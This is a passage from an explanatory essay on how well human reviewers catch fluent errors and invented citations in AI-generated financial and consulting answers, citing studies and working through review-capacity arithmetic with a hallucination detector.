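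There is little direct evidence on how many fluently worded errors reviewers catch in financial answers. In He and colleagues' test with planted errors, human readers scored an F1 of only 63.6, even though they knew to look for them. A reviewer who has just read 50 correct answers in a row may well do worse.

Experts can also miss errors when checking for them isn't their main job. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 of them. Three or more reviewers had read each paper. This doesn't show how often reviewers catch invented citations, because nobody knows how many papers containing them the reviewers rejected.

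A well-written answer can also make a capable person less accurate. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem that the researchers expected GPT-4 to get wrong. The consultants had to combine a company's figures with notes from interviews. About 84% of those who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but consultants may be just as ready to accept a persuasive answer.

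The people who spotted errors in the consulting reports often had knowledge that an ordinary reviewer lacks. Rudge knew the professor credited with a nonexistent book, and UBS knew how it used AI. A reviewer without such knowledge has to open the source, find the figure, and check its unit, year and company. A reviewer who only confirmed that the citations existed would have missed most of PwC's errors.

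Checking all 10,000 answers at three minutes each would take 500 hours. A bank with only 100 hours for review could check 2,000. If it chose them at random, they would include about 100 of the 500 errors, and reviewers with an 80% catch rate would stop 80. If a hallucination detector could pick out 2,000 answers that contained half of the errors, the same reviewers would stop 200 in the same time, and 300 would still reach customers.
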